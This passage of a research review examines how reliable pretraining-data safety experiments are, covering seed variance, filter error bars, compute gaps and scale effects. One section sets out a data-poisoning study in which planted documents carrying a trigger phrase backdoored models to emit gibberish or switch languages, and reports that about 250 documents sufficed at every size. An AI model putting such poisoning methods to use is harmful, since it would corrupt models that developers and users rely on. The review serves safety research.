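| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | Biology text removed | 1 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations; about 15,600 H100 hours |
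| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion, plus up to 5.5 billion of added documents | Text about AI removed or added | 1 | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations; about 20,000 H100 hours |

Of the five teams whose number of runs is known, only Li and colleagues repeated their training, and their experiment used by far the least compute. The 20,000 hours for Tice and colleagues include post-training, which the biology models did not undergo.

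The formula slightly underestimates the number of operations in real runs. O'Brien and colleagues measured about $8.32PD$, or $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The count was higher mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory.

### What the error bars cover

Tice and colleagues' error bars show the standard error across the eight versions of each test question. Suppose the score of training run $r$ on version $p$ is

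$$y_{r,p} = \mu + a_r + b_{r,p}$$

where $\mu$ is the score the recipe gives on average, $a_r$ is the luck of that run, and $b_{r,p}$ is the effect of the wording. The error bar is the spread of $b_{r,p}$ divided by $\sqrt{8}$. The luck of the run adds the same amount to all eight scores, so it can't show up in their spread. If a run came out 5 points too low, all eight scores would be about 5 points too low and the bar would be no longer than before.

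The team also tested its models every 2,000 steps during midtraining, but checkpoints from one run share their starting weights and earlier data, so they also share most of that run's random variation. Oddly, the misaligned-text model's rate of bad choices fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps, although the proportion of misaligned documents in its training text had not changed. The researchers found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain the drop.

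O'Brien and colleagues' error bars cover repeated attacks on the same trained model. They measure how reliable an attack is, not whether a second model trained on the same filtered text would resist it equally well.

Li and colleagues found that probes detect toxicity better in a model trained on 4chan text, and they report a p-value of 0.0002. The test seems to compare the models' 384 attention heads. All the heads in one model come from the same training run, so the p-value shows that these particular models differ, but not that the 4chan text caused the difference.

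### How far apart are two runs of the same recipe?

Researchers who have repeated their training runs disagree about how much repetition matters. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine new runs to each of five Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the random starting weights and the way documents were packed into batches. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent across runs, except in two of the ten runs at the largest size, where the training loss had spiked.

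Two training runs can produce models that get the same score but answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often pairs of runs agreed on individual questions, and agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical answers. Gender bias scores also varied a lot between runs, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests. Tests of safety interventions may have the same problem, because tests of propensity are more like bias tests than like tests of accuracy on science questions.

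*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports more pessimistic results from training 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run). Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the data stayed in the same order and only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag was one of the few stable measures.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial sequences helps a model, and repeated one comparison with three seeds. The ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over many tests, and the method added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain is clearly real. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the ordinary model's scores varied by 1.6 points across seeds, and the measured effect of the method ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A single run could have made the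 method appear either to harm grammar or to help it.

Gao and colleagues also found that averages varied less than single tests when they reran the last tenth of one model's training on three different sets of data. The average over ten tests stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, while scores on individual tests varied by up to 1.7 points. This probably understates the variation between full runs, because the three runs shared the first 90 per cent of their training.

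These figures allow a rough check on the main results. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. A difference $d$ is within two standard deviations of zero, and so could plausibly be luck, if

$$\sigma \ge \frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}}$$

The next table works out this value of $\sigma$ for six results.

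| Result | Difference (points) | $\sigma$ at which luck could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents, base model, article questions (44.7 to 9.2) | 35.5 | 12.6 |
| Whole Safety Pretraining package, after maths fine-tuning (38.8 to 23.0) | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| Text about AI filtered out, article questions (44.7 to 30.9) | 13.8 | 4.9 |
| Strong biology filter, cloze test (36.3 to 24.4) | 11.9 | 4.2 |
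| Misaligned documents, article questions (44.7 to 50.8) | 6.1 | 2.2 |
| Moral-education text, after maths fine-tuning (25.1 to 23.0) | 2.1 | 0.7 |

A spread of 1.6 points over three runs, as on BLiMP, suggests a $\sigma$ of about 1 point for a single test. With that much noise, the first four results are too large to attribute to chance, but the last could easily be chance. The misaligned-documents result is also large enough, unless tests of AI propensities are two or three times as noisy as tests of grammar. Nobody has measured whether they are, but the bias results in *PolyPythias* make it quite possible.

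The aligned-documents result also has something close to a replication. Tice and colleagues trained six base models with the aligned documents added at different stages, three on the ordinary corpus and three on the filtered one. All six chose the misaligned answer on 1 to 9 per cent of the article questions. The models seem to come from four separate pretraining runs, and it would be surprising if chance had lowered the rate in all four.

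Models with four combinations of filters scored much the same on the cloze test, but the list of released checkpoints suggests that they came from only two pretraining runs, with different midtraining afterwards. They therefore provide less replication of the biology filter's effect than four separate pretraining runs would. The unfiltered comparison model is a single run. Even so, a gap of about 10 points or more between the filtered and unfiltered models is hard to put down to chance when the filtered models' scores are this close together.

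Training each of Tice and colleagues' four main models twice more would take eight large runs and cost about $280,000 at the $1.75 per GPU-hour they assumed. They chose to use their compute for a wider range of interventions instead. At Li and colleagues' scale, ten repeats would take under 2,000 GPU-hours, about a tenth of what one 6.9-billion-parameter run takes. A team could therefore measure the noise in a new propensity test on small models before relying on it in large ones.

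### What else changes in a rerun

The text used to replace filtered data can also affect an experiment's results. Tice and colleagues used repeated text, so their filtered model trained on 453.5 billion different tokens of web text instead of 500 billion. This is probably harmless, because only about a tenth of the text was repeated once, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites earlier work in which the returns from repeated data diminished only after about four passes.

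The replacement documents in O'Brien and colleagues' midtraining data kept up the supply of science. But because the keyword search had flagged them, the filtered model was trained on more biology text resembling the removed material than the unfiltered model was. Any effect should favour the filtered model on ordinary biology, which may hide some of the damage the filter did there.

Changing the text also changes its order, because the training software reshuffles the new mixture. Tice and colleagues suspect that this caused some of the swings in their models' general ability. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) shows how much a reshuffle can do. Its experiments trained a 300-million-parameter model five times in each of three ways, and measured the standard deviation of the final loss:

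- 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed
- 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed
- 0.0072 when only the data order changed

Changing only the order of the training text produced almost as much variation as changing everything. Giving both matched models the same starting weights therefore removes little of the random variation, because altering the text also changes its order.

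The recipe can also bias the comparison. The developers of DCLM, the web corpus behind both 6.9-billion-parameter studies, tuned it on benchmarks that include MMLU, easy science questions, school maths and everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues point out that any added text moves the mixture away from that tuned optimum. Their scores fit this fairly well. The model with aligned documents throughout lost an average of 7 points on those four tests and 1 point on the three others.

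I expect a smaller loss from this cause alone, though, because a mixture near its optimum should lose little from a 1 per cent change.

One of the three other tests was also so hard that the unfiltered model scored only 11 per cent, so the score had little room to fall. Tuning, the content of the documents and luck could each explain part of the drop, and only repeated runs would separate their effects.

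### The gap to the largest models

For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens, the formula gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

Outside estimates have put the largest training runs at around $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, roughly 22,000 times as many as the biology and AI-documents runs used. Companies rarely publish the real figure, and newer runs may be larger. By a separate rough calculation, a trillion-parameter model trained on the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter would need $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about 5,000 times as many as those runs.

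A gap of this size limits what the tests can measure, which is one reason the biology study relied on proxy questions. It also means that a result might reverse in larger models. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports such a reversal. The experiments used a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and five filtered versions that kept between 2 and 50 per cent of the text. Models with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the full sample than on any filtered version, given enough passes over the data.

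A researcher who had stopped at 15 million parameters would have drawn the wrong conclusion about larger models. The reversal may be far off, because the paper predicts that all of Common Crawl could become the best choice at about $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times more than the largest estimate above. The result concerns quality filters and general prediction error, so it doesn't show that safety filters stop working. It does suggest that discarding harmless text, as the biology filters did, could hurt a large developer's model more than a small developer's.

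### Do a few missed documents matter more in a larger corpus?

Every filter misses some documents. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98 per cent of the proxy documents in a labelled test set. If one document in 10,000 covered the unwanted topic, their corpus of 410 million documents would contain 41,000 of them, and the filter would miss about 820. Reflection AI's Beam trained on about 43 times as many tokens. On a corpus of that size, the same filter would miss about 35,000 documents, although they would make up the same tiny share of the text.

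The larger corpus is no worse if a model's knowledge depends on the share, but if it depends on the number, the larger developer needs a far better filter, catching about 99.95 per cent, to get back to 820.

The best evidence that the number of documents can matter comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

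The team planted 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained every configuration with three seeds, for 72 models in all. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training text. This result is much better supported than most in the table because the runs were repeated and the pattern was consistent across four model sizes.

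Souly and colleagues used the open Pythia recipe to study a second attack, which makes the model switch from English to German. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway checkpoint, with the original optimizer state. The number of planted documents again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the attack, and the rate depended on how the team had mixed in the planted documents.

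The experiment doesn't show that 250 missed documents would be enough to teach a large model a dangerous subject. All 250 planted documents taught the same simple association, and the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so no other text could contradict or dilute that association. Missed biology documents would cover many different facts, each of which might come up only once or twice, and they wouldn't be designed to be learned.

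Other findings are mixed. The effect of token filtering, compared with no filtering, grew with model size, which is reassuring up to 1.8 billion parameters. But *A Bitter Lesson* found that larger models gained from extra documents whose words were in random order, while the smallest did not. If large models can learn something useful from scrambled text, they may also learn more than small models from the fragments a filter leaves behind.

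If the number of added documents needed stayed nearly constant as models grew, a developer could steer a much larger model with the same small collection. Tice and colleagues list this as an open question. The comparison with poisoning is again loose, since their documents have to compete with everything else about AI in the corpus, and OpenAI's larger model responded less to them.

Souly and colleagues' design could answer the question for knowledge. A team would invent a set of facts, write documents about them, and train three models at each of the four sizes. One model would see none of the documents, another would see the same number at every size, and the third would see the same share of its corpus at every size. If the models given a fixed number learn the facts about equally well at every size, missed documents become a bigger problem as corpora grow. At 20 tokens per parameter,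 training all twelve models would take about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, less than four of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs.
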